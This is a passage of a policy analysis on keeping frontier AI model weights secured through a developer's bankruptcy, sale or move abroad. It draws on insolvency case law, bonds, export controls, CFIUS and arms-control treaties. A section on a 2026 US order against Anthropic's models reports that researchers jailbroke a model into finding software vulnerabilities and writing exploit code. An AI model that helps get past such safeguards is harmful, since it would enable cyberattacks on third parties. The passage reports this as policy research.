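If guarding A's weights cost more than they would sell for, the majority's rule would probably stop a trustee from dismissing the guards. But a footnote limits the rule to "imminent and identifiable harm" and excludes speculative future violations. The trustee could argue that a theft of the weights is speculative. The regulator could answer this much better if it already had test results showing what the model can do without its filter, so it should require those tests while A is solvent.

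### Sealing oil wells before paying creditors

The Supreme Court of Canada went further in the case of Redwater, an Alberta oil and gas company that went bankrupt in 2015. Redwater had 127 wells, pipelines and facilities, according to Siskinds' *Supreme Court of Canada Orders Trustee in Bankruptcy to Comply*. Most of the wells were dry. Redwater's licences required it to dismantle each site at the end of its life and restore the land. This work would have cost millions of dollars more than the sites were worth.

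After the oil and gas company Redwater went bankrupt, its trustee disowned the useless sites and planned to sell the productive ones for the creditors. Alberta's energy regulator ordered the trustee to dismantle the disowned sites. Two lower courts sided with the trustee, but the Supreme Court of Canada reversed them by five votes to two in *Orphan Well Association v. Grant Thornton Ltd* (2019). According to the court's official summary, the majority reasoned that federal bankruptcy law protects a trustee from paying for a clean-up with its own money, but doesn't release the bankrupt company's property from the duty. The majority also found that the duty was not a debt to be ranked among the creditors' claims, because Redwater owed it to the public and nearby landowners, and the regulator was enforcing it. The sale proceeds therefore had to go to the clean-up before any creditor received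 anything.

Justice Suzanne Côté, dissenting, thought that federal law did let the trustee walk away from the wells and that the orders were ordinary claims for money. The majority's distinction is easier to accept when the case is compared with NextWave, where the US Supreme Court treated a duty to pay the regulator as a debt. Redwater had to do physical work. A's duty to guard its weights also requires work, even though A has to pay people to do it. According to Mondaq's *Expanding Redwater beyond oil and gas*, regulators in other industries can probably rely on the ruling.

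Redwater's trustee wanted to keep the valuable part of the business and abandon the rest. A's trustee might do the same by selling the newest model and no longer guarding older versions that no buyer wants. Alberta's regulator could refuse to transfer a licence until the company had met its responsibilities. A frontier regulator with a consent rule could also refuse to approve the sale until the trustee had dealt with every copy and version.

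### Giving up a licence in England

In English law, section 178 of the Insolvency Act 1986 lets a liquidator disclaim "onerous property", which ends the company's rights and liabilities in it. This could defeat A's conditions. Anyone who suffers a loss from the disclaimer can claim for it as a creditor.

In 1999 the Court of Appeal had to decide whether this power covered waste licences. Celtic Extraction ran a landfill near Swansea, and Bluestone Chemicals stored and treated chemical waste in Wrexham. According to Estates Gazette's *Official Receiver v Environment Agency*, Celtic had liabilities of £232,975, and its only asset was £8,863 owed by customers, most of which was security for a bank loan. Bluestone was about £1.1 million short of what it owed, and its site needed work that might cost £300,000.

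Lord Justice Morritt held that a waste licence was property because a qualified applicant was entitled to one, the holder could transfer it with the regulator's approval, and it had value. A frontier licence under a consent rule might well pass the same test. He also held that the liquidator could disclaim the waste licence. The environmental statute provided that a licence continued until the regulator revoked it or accepted its surrender, but Morritt read this as limiting what the parties could do, not as preventing disclaimer under insolvency law. He accepted that polluters should pay, but saw no reason why an insolvent polluter's unsecured creditors should pay instead.

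Under the ruling, a disclaimer would end both the company's duties and the regulator's emergency powers, which applied only "while a licence is in force". If A's liquidator disclaimed a frontier licence with the same wording, the weights would still be on the servers with no conditions attached to them.

Morritt also described how Parliament had avoided this for coal licences in 1994, by providing that a licence is not property for insolvency purposes. The same section of the 1994 Act requires security for the holder's liabilities and lets the coal authority apply to defer or cancel the company's dissolution. A statute on frontier AI could copy all three provisions.

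### Why Scotland reached a different answer

The Scottish Coal Company, which ran open-cast mines, went into liquidation in 2013. *Abandonment of Land and the Scottish Coal Case* (Combe and Rudd, 2018) puts the cost of complying with environmental rules at its unsold sites at about £478,000 a month. Pinsent Masons (2013) reported that the liquidators expected to run out of money in 20 to 22 months without paying any creditor. That implies they had roughly £10 million, while restoring the sites would have cost about £73 million, according to Chase Cambria.

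Lord Hodge, the first judge, let the liquidators give up both the land and the water licences. The appeal court reversed him in December 2013. On the land, it held that Scots law has no process by which an owner can "transfer land into oblivion". That part of the ruling wouldn't help a regulator stop A's weights being abandoned, because Scots law does let people abandon movable property.

Morton Fraser MacRoberts' *Liquidators cannot disclaim title to land in Scotland or abandon environmental licences* explains that the water regulations made the liquidator responsible for compliance and set out their own procedure for surrendering a licence. The court held that, because of this procedure, the liquidators could not use their general power to disclaim the licences. They had to pay for compliance as an expense of the liquidation, ahead of ordinary debts, but only from the company's assets and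 only until the company was dissolved.

The two British rulings differ mainly because the environmental rules they applied were different. A legislature could therefore get the Scottish result for frontier models by naming the liquidator as the person who must comply and providing only one way to surrender the licence.

Giving a duty priority over creditors doesn't increase the money available to perform it. *Lessons from Scotland* (Mamutse, 2020) describes Doonin Plant, a waste company whose liquidators had £600,000 to comply with clean-up notices that would cost between £2.3 million and £3.7 million. A Scottish court ruled in 2018 that the clean-up came ahead of unsecured creditors, according to Pinsent Masons' *Scottish court gives clean up costs priority over creditor repayment*, but the full £600,000 would have paid for about a quarter of the work at most.

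### Money set aside before a reactor closes

The NRC deals with this problem by requiring reactor owners to provide for decommissioning while they can still afford it. Its regulation 10 CFR 50.75 sets a minimum amount using a formula based on the reactor's type and size. The owner must adjust this amount each year for the cost of labour, energy and waste burial. Instead of a prepaid trust like Pilgrim's, an owner can use a surety bond, insurance or a parent company's guarantee, and a utility with regulated prices can build up the trust gradually. Because the owner doesn't control the trust, creditors find it much harder to reach the money.

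The owner reports on the fund every two years while the reactor runs, and every year once closure is less than five years away. Under 10 CFR 50.54(cc), the owner must also notify the NRC in writing immediately after a bankruptcy petition is filed by or against it, its parent or an affiliate. The notice must name the court and the filing date.

A reactor's owner files that notice after the bankruptcy has begun. That would be late for an AI developer, because engineers can find other jobs within weeks and many would probably have left by then. A frontier regulator could require notice when A's cash would cover less than six months of operating costs, and again if A misses a payment to its cloud provider or its staff.

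### What six months would cost developer A

A's model is a file of about 2 terabytes, so storing it costs almost nothing. The main costs are the people who guard it and, if the service stays open, monitoring its users. The estimate below compares six months with the model switched off to six months with the service running. All prices and staffing levels are illustrative assumptions, not figures from a developer's accounts.

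| Item | Assumption | Switched off | Service running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 20 copies and versions of 2 terabytes, at $25 per terabyte a month | $0.006m | $0.006m |
| Secured site and monitoring equipment | $200,000 a month | $1.2m | $1.2m |
| Round-the-clock watch | Ten people at $250,000 a year | $1.25m | $1.25m |
| Security engineers | Six at $500,000 a year | $1.5m | $1.5m |
| Filter and testing engineers | Two or twelve at $600,000 a year | $0.6m | $3.6m |
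| Reviewers of flagged conversations | 60 at $150,000 a year | none | $4.5m |
| Computing for the misuse filter | $500,000 a month | none | $3.0m |
| Retention payments | Half of the engineers' pay for the period | $1.05m | $2.55m |
| Incident reports, lawyers and an outside audit | Fixed sum | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| **Total** | | **$6.1m** | **$18.1m** |

The watch covers two posts at all hours, or 336 hours a week. That takes at least eight people working 40 hours each, and ten allows for holidays and illness. The number of reviewers is based on an assumed 10 million conversations a day, with the filter sending one in 10,000 to a person. At 15 minutes each, those 1,000 conversations take 250 hours a day. If each reviewer works through six hours of conversations a day, five days a week, A needs 58 reviewers (250 ÷ 6 × 7 ÷ 5), or about 60.

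The filter costs 5 per cent of the assumed $10 million a month for running the model. The table excludes both that $10 million and the revenue because serving customers is a business choice. Without the retention payments, the total for the running service would be about $31 million a year, close to the $30 million assumed earlier for B's guarantee.

### How large a bond to require

A regulator doesn't need to keep A's service open, so the bond can be much smaller than the cost of running it for six months. Suppose A takes a month to move its customers elsewhere, at a cost of $3.0 million, and then switches the model off for five months, which costs another $5.1 million. A supervised handover or deletion would add $0.5 million, bringing the total to $8.6 million. Adding 50% for errors and delay raises the bond to about $13 million, and the extra money would pay to guard the weights for roughly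 four more months if the case overran.

The answer is most sensitive to pay. If A's engineers cost twice as much, the bond would have to be about $19 million.

A surety company might charge 2 per cent a year, or $260,000, for a $13 million bond, though it could ask a weak start-up for more or demand cash as security. The bond's terms should require the surety to pay the regulator or an approved custodian directly, because money paid to A could end up with its creditors. The surety should also have to pay as soon as A misses a duty, without waiting for a court to settle who was at fault.

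Insurance could serve the same purpose, but only if the policy continued when A stopped paying premiums. Neither the bond nor this kind of policy would compensate people harmed by the model, so A would need separate liability cover for that.

### Sale, custody or deletion

The bond pays for a limited period, so the regulator also has to decide what happens when it ends. Mamutse describes what can go wrong if it doesn't. The administrator managing the insolvent company Dawson International had taken over equipment that cleaned polluted groundwater. Consultants advised him that it no longer did much good, but the Environment Agency maintained that he had to keep it running indefinitely, whatever the cost. After more than five years he still couldn't distribute the company's money.

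A sale to an approved buyer is the best outcome for the creditors. In the earlier example, company B offered $420 million for A's weights. Guarding them for six months would cost about 1.5 per cent of that, so the bond might never be needed. The bond matters more for old models. If a $1 billion model loses half its value every year, its price falls below the $12 million annual cost of guarding it after a little over six years, when it may still be dangerous.

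A public body could take custody of a model that has no suitable buyer. In the AI:FAR blueprint, Avin's *AI Regulation*, this happens only after the developer has had exclusive use of its model for some years, much as a drug company does under a patent. Outside auditors then assess the model at regular intervals. If they judge it dangerous, the public body takes it over; otherwise, the developer or someone else releases it as open source. Avin lists the creation of such bodies as "not started".

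The custodian suggested earlier for lenders would have a narrower job, storing the weights without running them. A's creditors would keep the right to any money from a later sale. Custody would also be cheaper per model if many models shared a site. The site, the watch and the security engineers in the table cost $7.9 million a year, or $790,000 per model if ten models shared them.

But one vault with ten frontier models would be a very attractive target. The government that ran it might also be tempted to use the models itself, especially for military or intelligence work. An international consortium would be less likely to do this, but its members would have to agree on who could open the vault.

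Deleting a copy of the weights ends both the risk from that copy and the cost of guarding it. It is also far cheaper than cleaning up an oil well or a mine. Restoring Scottish Coal's sites would have cost about seven times the money its liquidators had, while A could erase its servers for a tiny fraction of B's bid. The regulator would still have to prove that no other copy exists. The regulator should also keep the test records, and a court may need a copy of the model as evidence if people are suing over it.

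A licence should settle what happens to the model before the developer can be dissolved, since the duty to comply may end with the company. In Scotland, a dissolved company's land can pass to the Crown, which may refuse it. A regulator shouldn't rely on a rule like that to decide who owns a frontier model.

### The creditors' objection to deletion

A's creditors would object that deletion destroys the most valuable thing A owns. If B's $420 million offer were available, they would be right, and the regulator should approve the sale if B is qualified. The case is harder if only unqualified buyers have made offers. The creditors could then argue that the weights have a real market price and that the regulator is making them pay for the public's safety. Morritt's judgment in Celtic gives this argument some support. John Gibbons, who dissented when a US appeals court heard Midlantic, also warned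 that wiping out a secured lender's interest could raise a constitutional question about the taking of property.

As with the trading firm's bid, the creditors were never entitled to the price an unlawful buyer would pay. A lender can read the licence before making the loan and charge for the risk. Mondaq's *Insolvency and environmental issues before the Supreme Court of Canada* draws much the same lesson for secured lenders from Redwater. This reply works well against a bank but is much weaker against A's cleaners or a small supplier, who had no realistic chance to study A's licence. The law could protect them by requiring their claims to be paid from the bond, up to a fixed sum.

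If B knows that the regulator will delete the weights after six months, it can wait until the last week and offer very little. The regulator could reduce the pressure on creditors to accept a low offer by letting them pay to extend the period, at about $1 million a month on the figures above. Creditors who expected a good offer would have a reason to pay. Small creditors may find this difficult to organise, so the trustee should be able to pay from A's remaining money if the bankruptcy court agrees.

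## Can a government stop licensed weights from going to a foreign buyer?

The highest bid for developer A's model may come from another country. The US government has three main ways to stop such a sale: limits on who may own a licensed company, reviews of foreign investment, and export controls on the technology. The first two mostly concern who owns A. Only export controls deal directly with a copy of the weights, and in November 2026 the government repealed the one control it had written for weights. It can still order a single company to stop, as it did with Anthropic in June.

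### Limits on foreign owners

Under section 103 of the Atomic Energy Act, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may not license a commercial reactor to a foreigner, or to a company that a foreign person, company or government owns, controls or "dominates". The act gives no percentage, so the NRC must look at who really makes the decisions. Congress eased the ban in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, and the NRC can now license companies with owners from India or from most members of the OECD, a group of mainly wealthy democracies, if it finds no threat to national security or to public health and safety.

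Section 310 of the Communications Act sets percentage limits on foreign ownership instead. No foreign government may hold a radio licence. For broadcasters, phone companies and some aviation services, section 310(b) lets foreign investors own up to 20 per cent of the company that holds the licence, or up to 25 per cent of a US parent that controls it. The FCC can allow more than 25 per cent in the parent, so in practice that figure is mainly the threshold above which the FCC has to examine the investor.

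A percentage threshold for ownership is easy to check but also easy to avoid. An investor with 24 per cent of A's parent would be under the FCC's ceiling but could still have a contract that let it veto A's releases. The NRC's broader test could cover that investor. A frontier AI regulator could use a percentage threshold to decide who must file and the broader test to decide who is in control. It could also review buyers from allied countries faster, though those buyers may still have poor security.

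Limits on foreign ownership only stop buyers who need a licence. A foreign company that buys a US reactor needs one because the reactor stays in the US, but a foreign company that buys a copy of a US developer's weights and runs it in its own country has no reason to apply for a US licence. The sale doesn't breach the limits on the developer either, because the developer's owners haven't changed.

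### What investment review can stop

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews deals that could give a foreign buyer control of a US business. It can also review some smaller stakes in companies that have critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, for example if the investor would get a board seat or see confidential technical information. CFIUS can negotiate conditions, such as keeping the foreign owner's staff away from certain systems. If conditions aren't enough, the President can block the deal, or order the buyer to sell if the deal has already closed.

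CFIUS could therefore examine B's purchase of A's shares. It could also examine a foreign buyer that got A's business through a bankruptcy or a loan default. This fills a gap in the Bankruptcy Code, which does not require a judge to ask whether a bidder is a security risk.

But CFIUS can review a sale only if it includes a US business. If B buys only a copy of the weights, A keeps its staff, servers and customers, so the sale probably falls outside the committee's powers. The same is true of an ordinary software licence. When Congress last expanded those powers, in 2018, it considered covering transfers of technology from US companies to foreign partners through joint ventures and similar arrangements, but left them to export controls.

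The power to reverse a deal is also less useful for weights than for most businesses. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 and merged it into TikTok. In August 2020, after a CFIUS review, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the assets behind TikTok's US business. Such an order can change who owns a company, but it can't recover copies of the weights made before the sale. CFIUS would therefore have to finish its review before anyone from B could access A's servers.

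### Controls on the weights themselves

Export controls can keep applying after the first sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs them, can require permission for exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes of user or use within one foreign country. It also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export". If B bought A's weights with permission and wanted to resell them to company C, it might need permission again. The controls could also bind C, which a contract between A and B could not do.

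BIS wrote such a control for weights into its AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. The control covered what BIS called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", meaning models that have both civilian and military uses and whose developers keep the weights private. The threshold was 10^26 training operations. The rule never took practical effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS began to withdraw the rule and told its staff not to enforce it.

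The formal repeal took another 18 months. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a rule effective 19 November 2026 removed the control on weights, along with a related provision on products made abroad. BIS (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop foreign companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. The rule covers chips and servers, and BIS has not replaced the control on weights.

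The repeal may also have weakened CFIUS. The law governing CFIUS defines "critical technology" partly by the export control lists, so CFIUS could more easily review a small foreign stake in A while weights were on a list.

Still, the chip rule contains two ideas that would suit weights. First, it can apply long after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs permission for chips it already has if it starts selling more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The supplier must warn the data centre about this in advance. Second, the rule depends partly on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Suppose B is based in Singapore and buys A's weights lawfully, and two years later a Chinese company buys B. The weights stay on the same servers in the same country, so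 the takeover would not trigger a control based only on destination, but one based on the ultimate parent could require B to apply again.

The chip rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and it supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over such services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Congress has not passed that bill. Controlling the delivery of a weights file would avoid much of this problem, because the buyer receives the technology itself.

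The table compares the three tools, assuming that BIS restores a control like the one from January 2025 and that nobody needs a licence just to hold weights.

| Deal | Ownership limit | CFIUS | Export control on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| B buys all of A's shares | Applies | Applies | Applies only if foreign staff or servers get the weights |
| B buys a copy and takes it abroad | Doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply | Applies |
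| B's US subsidiary buys a copy and runs it in the United States | Applies only if the subsidiary needs a licence to run it | Probably doesn't apply | Applies only if foreign staff or servers get the weights |
| B pays to use the model through A's website | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Disputed |
| A publishes the weights | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

B's best option might be to hold the weights through a US subsidiary. Export rules generally treat a company formed under US law as American even if a foreign company owns it. If the subsidiary employed only US citizens and kept the weights in Virginia, B could decide how to use the model without exporting it or buying a US business. A frontier regulator could prevent this by requiring a licence to run the model and applying an ownership limit to applicants.

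### The order to cut off Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order that effectively took both off the market.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report, adds that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement had no end date and covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

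Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not describe the evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards.

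Anthropic cut off every customer, American or not, because the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. An internet address can suggest which country a user is in, but not their citizenship. Many people also reached Fable through other companies' software. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that a business with Fable built into its internal tools might give access to foreign employees who never log in to Anthropic. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

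The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when the company tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the outcome. But if the results are right, keeping foreigners away from Fable did little to keep this capability from them.

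The government's concern about Mythos was more substantial. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A jailbreak that gave the public those abilities through Fable would have been serious. Anthropic says the Amazon technique did not do that, and nobody had found one that did.

### How the order ended

The two sides negotiated for the next 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 but kept the right to change the scope of the restrictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. He also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Exempting Anthropic's staff made sense for safety, because barring foreign engineers from a model may also remove some of the people who maintain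 its safeguards.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable to the public the next day. In the meantime, the company had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's testing centre tried the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong.

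Lutnick's letter said that Anthropic had agreed in return to find and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity (*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Reuters, in The Straits Times). Lutnick also said publicly that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

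Anthropic's promises look a lot like licence conditions, but a company that bought only the weights would have promised the government nothing. The original order had a similar weakness. BIS can put an item on a public list, which binds everyone, or write to one company, which generally binds only that company. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, so if Anthropic had sold the weights to another US company on 11 June, he would probably have needed to write to that company too.

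Speed would have been a problem too. Anthropic could switch off a website within hours, but A's 2 terabytes of weights would reach a foreign buyer in under half an hour on a fast line. After that, US officials could fine the buyer, prosecute it or cut it off from American technology. They would need the local government's help to search its data centre abroad, and a treaty could provide for that help.

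### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick relied on two powers. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate export regulation lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service.

The law firm Mayer Brown identifies three new steps in the order in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). First, the order treated the model itself as controlled technology, where the January 2025 rule had covered only weights. Second, it treated using the model over the internet as an export, although BIS had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user never receives its code or underlying technology. Third, it applied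 a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern.

The remote-use argument matters most for a sale of weights. A foreign customer who queries A's model gets answers without receiving the weights, but sending the file abroad gives the customer the technology itself. A court could therefore reject the June order's treatment of remote use and still uphold an order against the sale of a copy. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.

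The other main dispute was about procedure. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Representative Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

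Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review took place and that a letter to a single company doesn't require one (S&P Global, 2026). After a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order. "It was based on our evaluation of the risks," he said. He also suggested that the order would influence other developers, who now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use the voluntary process.

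*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, from the newsletter Transformer, supports government oversight of dangerous models but calls this intervention the worst version of a licensing system, because the government acted after release and without a published test or threshold. It also argues that officials wanted to stop everyone from using Fable and knew that a ban on foreigners would do so. Axios had quoted an official saying that the administration first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. In August, Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published a letter in which senators objected that the two sides had settled the matter out of public view.

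Kessler's defence explains why the government could act quickly, but not why nobody outside the negotiations could learn the standard for lifting the order over the next 18 days. A real emergency might justify a secret order for a few days. Anthropic's position, that the government should be able to block an unsafe release through a clear statutory process, is close to what its critics in Congress were asking for. For a sale of weights, that process could include a short automatic freeze while the parties wait up to a week for the government's reasons, because the weights can't be recalled after they are transferred.

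*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the order showed foreign customers they could lose a frontier model overnight, even in countries friendly to the United States. That gives their governments a reason to build their own models or rely on models with public weights. A foreign buyer might also prefer owning a copy of A's weights to renting access that Washington can cut off, so tighter control of access could increase demand for copies.

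### When China is the seller's government

China has used similar powers to stop technology from leaving. In August 2020, while ByteDance was under US pressure to sell TikTok's American business, the Chinese government added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports. That category included TikTok's algorithm for choosing videos, so ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to sell it, even if the United States forced it to sell the business.

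When the TikTok deal closed in January 2026, a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors took over the US app's data and algorithm security. ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20 per cent and licensed the algorithm to the venture, which agreed to retrain it on American users' data. A frontier developer and a foreign buyer might make the same compromise if the developer's government allowed a software licence but refused a sale. A regulator would then have to treat the licence as seriously as a sale.

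China also claims some control over companies that have moved abroad. Manus, which makes AI agents, began in China and later moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. China's commerce ministry first responded in January 2026, announcing that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology transfers and overseas investment. Moving abroad may therefore not free a developer from its original country's controls, at least if it did some of the work there. If A moved from the United States to Singapore before selling, the move itself might count as an export, and the US government could make a similar claim about weights that A had trained in Texas.

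The two governments could also make conflicting demands. The US might order a Chinese owner to sell a model while China banned the export of its weights. The owner could obey both only by shutting the model down or selling the business without it.

### Why published weights escape all three

Anyone can download published weights without buying a company or asking the developer, so a licensing agency has no foreign owner to reject and CFIUS has no investment to review. US export rules generally don't cover technology that its owner has made freely available to the public, and the January 2025 control applied only to closed models.

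Under that control, A might have needed permission to sell its weights to one foreign hospital, but it could have published them without it, making them available to anyone in the world, including foreign armies. The voluntary US review of new models also leaves out open-weight models, according to クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), whose headline calls this a strange place to draw the line.

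The exemption protects researchers and small companies, who depend on published models. A US ban on publication would probably face a free speech challenge, and it wouldn't stop developers in other countries from publishing theirs. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was one of the weaker models that found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face and that Singapore's national AI programme builds on them. If foreign buyers can get nearly the same abilities from a public Chinese model, refusing to sell them A's model reduces US influence and adds little to US security.

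That argument is weaker for the most dangerous abilities. RUSI finds that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed sharply in cybersecurity, but that closed models are still better at the hardest work on exploiting vulnerabilities. Models with that advantage are the ones a government would most want to keep from a hostile buyer, and publishing them would do the most damage.

A government therefore has to act before the upload. A's duty to keep its weights on secured servers already bars A from publishing them, but it does not bind B. If the government permits a sale to B, it should require B and any later buyer to promise not to publish the weights. It could punish B for breaking that promise, but it could not recover the copies others had already downloaded.

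## How could an international agreement deal with buyers in non-member states?

An international agreement binds only the states that join it, and those states must impose its rules on companies under their jurisdiction. Suppose developer A's weights pass to company B in a country that hasn't joined the agreement behind A's licence. A's regulator can't inspect B's servers, and B's government has no duty under the agreement to do so. Treaties on chemical weapons, nuclear material, ozone-depleting gases and satellites all have rules for similar problems. Most of those rules assume that an inspector can weigh or count the goods, so they would need changes before they could apply to model weights, which are digital files.

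### Four routes out of the agreement

The most direct way for a buyer in a non-member state to acquire a model is to buy its weights. By selling them, the developer would break its licence condition to keep them on secured servers in member states. Its regulator could fine it or revoke its licence, but neither penalty would make the buyer run a misuse filter.

B could instead buy A's parent company. A, its staff and its servers would stay in the member state, so the regulator could still inspect them and suspend the service. But B could choose A's directors, who could quickly have the weights copied abroad. The regulator would have time to act after the purchase, but perhaps not much warning before the weights were transferred.

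A could also relocate without selling anything, as the agent developer Manus did when it moved from China to Singapore. If A took its engineers and servers to a non-member state, its owner and the name on its licence might stay the same. A consent rule that applied only to sales would not cover the move.

Finally, A's home state could withdraw from the agreement. A's licence might remain valid under national law, but the other members could no longer insist that anyone enforce it. This is the hardest case, because the agreement relies on A's home state to block the other three routes.

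### Chemical weapons and graded bans

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three lists called schedules and places the tightest trade restrictions on the most dangerous ones. The restrictions are in an annex, which binds members as fully as the main articles do, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals that have been used as weapons, or easily could be, and have little or no peaceful use. A member may send them only to another member, as the WTO's *International export regulations and control* explains, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third state. US rules therefore ban all re-exports of Schedule 1 chemicals, even to other members, according to the US Bureau of Industry and Security.

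According to the US rulemaking document *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, members had to stop both importing Schedule 2 chemicals from non-members and exporting them to non-members after 28 April 2000. The three-year delay gave countries time to join before they lost the trade.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may sell Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large amounts, to non-members if the buyer has an end-use certificate. Wallonia's *Schedule 3 products*, a Belgian guide for exporters, describes the certificate as a statement that the chemicals are for peaceful purposes. The US rules in *Chemical Weapons Convention Requirements* (2009) require the importing country's government to issue it, so a company's own promise isn't enough.

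An AI agreement could grade models in the same way. Members could keep the weights of the most dangerous models among themselves and allow no resale, while an older model could go to a non-member whose government certified its use. The grade should depend on what the model can do without its filters, since the filters may not come with the file. The certificate would also have to last much longer than one for chemicals, because a factory uses up a shipment, while B could run the same weights for years and change what it uses them for.

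The chemical bans place little burden on members because nearly every country has joined. The OPCW (2024), which oversees the Convention, found that only about 70 per cent of the 193 members had fully written the duty to report transfers into national law. A company can therefore send a chemical to a member state that has no complete system for tracking it. An AI agreement should take into account whether the buyer's state enforces the rules, as well as whether it has signed.

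The Chemical Weapons Convention also relies heavily on quantities. No member may possess more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, according to OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, and exporters in Wallonia must declare annual Schedule 3 trade from 500 kilograms per product and country. A one-tonne limit works because making a second tonne takes ingredients and a plant. A buyer in a non-member state could turn one copy of a model's weights into a thousand in an afternoon, so the only useful limit for a non-member would be zero copies.

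### Nuclear material and the supplier's consent

Under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members may not supply nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounts and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts the material to weapons.

Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the exporting state is responsible for a shipment of nuclear material until the receiving state takes over, which must happen by the time the material reaches its destination. Inspectors can compare the two states' records, and any difference, such as 100 kilograms shipped but 98 received, has to be explained.

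In an AI sale, this handover would work for B's copy. B's government could accept responsibility for it from the moment of delivery. But comparing records wouldn't reveal a copy that A had kept, so A's home state would have to stay responsible for A's copies.

Countries that supply nuclear material also set their own conditions. Under section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, agreements to supply nuclear material generally require the partner country to get US consent before passing it on. The United States can usually also demand the material back if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement. In theory, the consent rule would work well for AI, since the buyer's government could promise to block any resale that the seller's home state had not approved. The right of return would be almost useless, because the buyer could return the model and keep a copy.

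Nuclear suppliers also keep some influence after a sale, since most reactors need fresh fuel and the supplier can stop sending it. B would need nothing more from A to keep running the model, but it would need chips, and a country that makes chips could refuse to sell it more.

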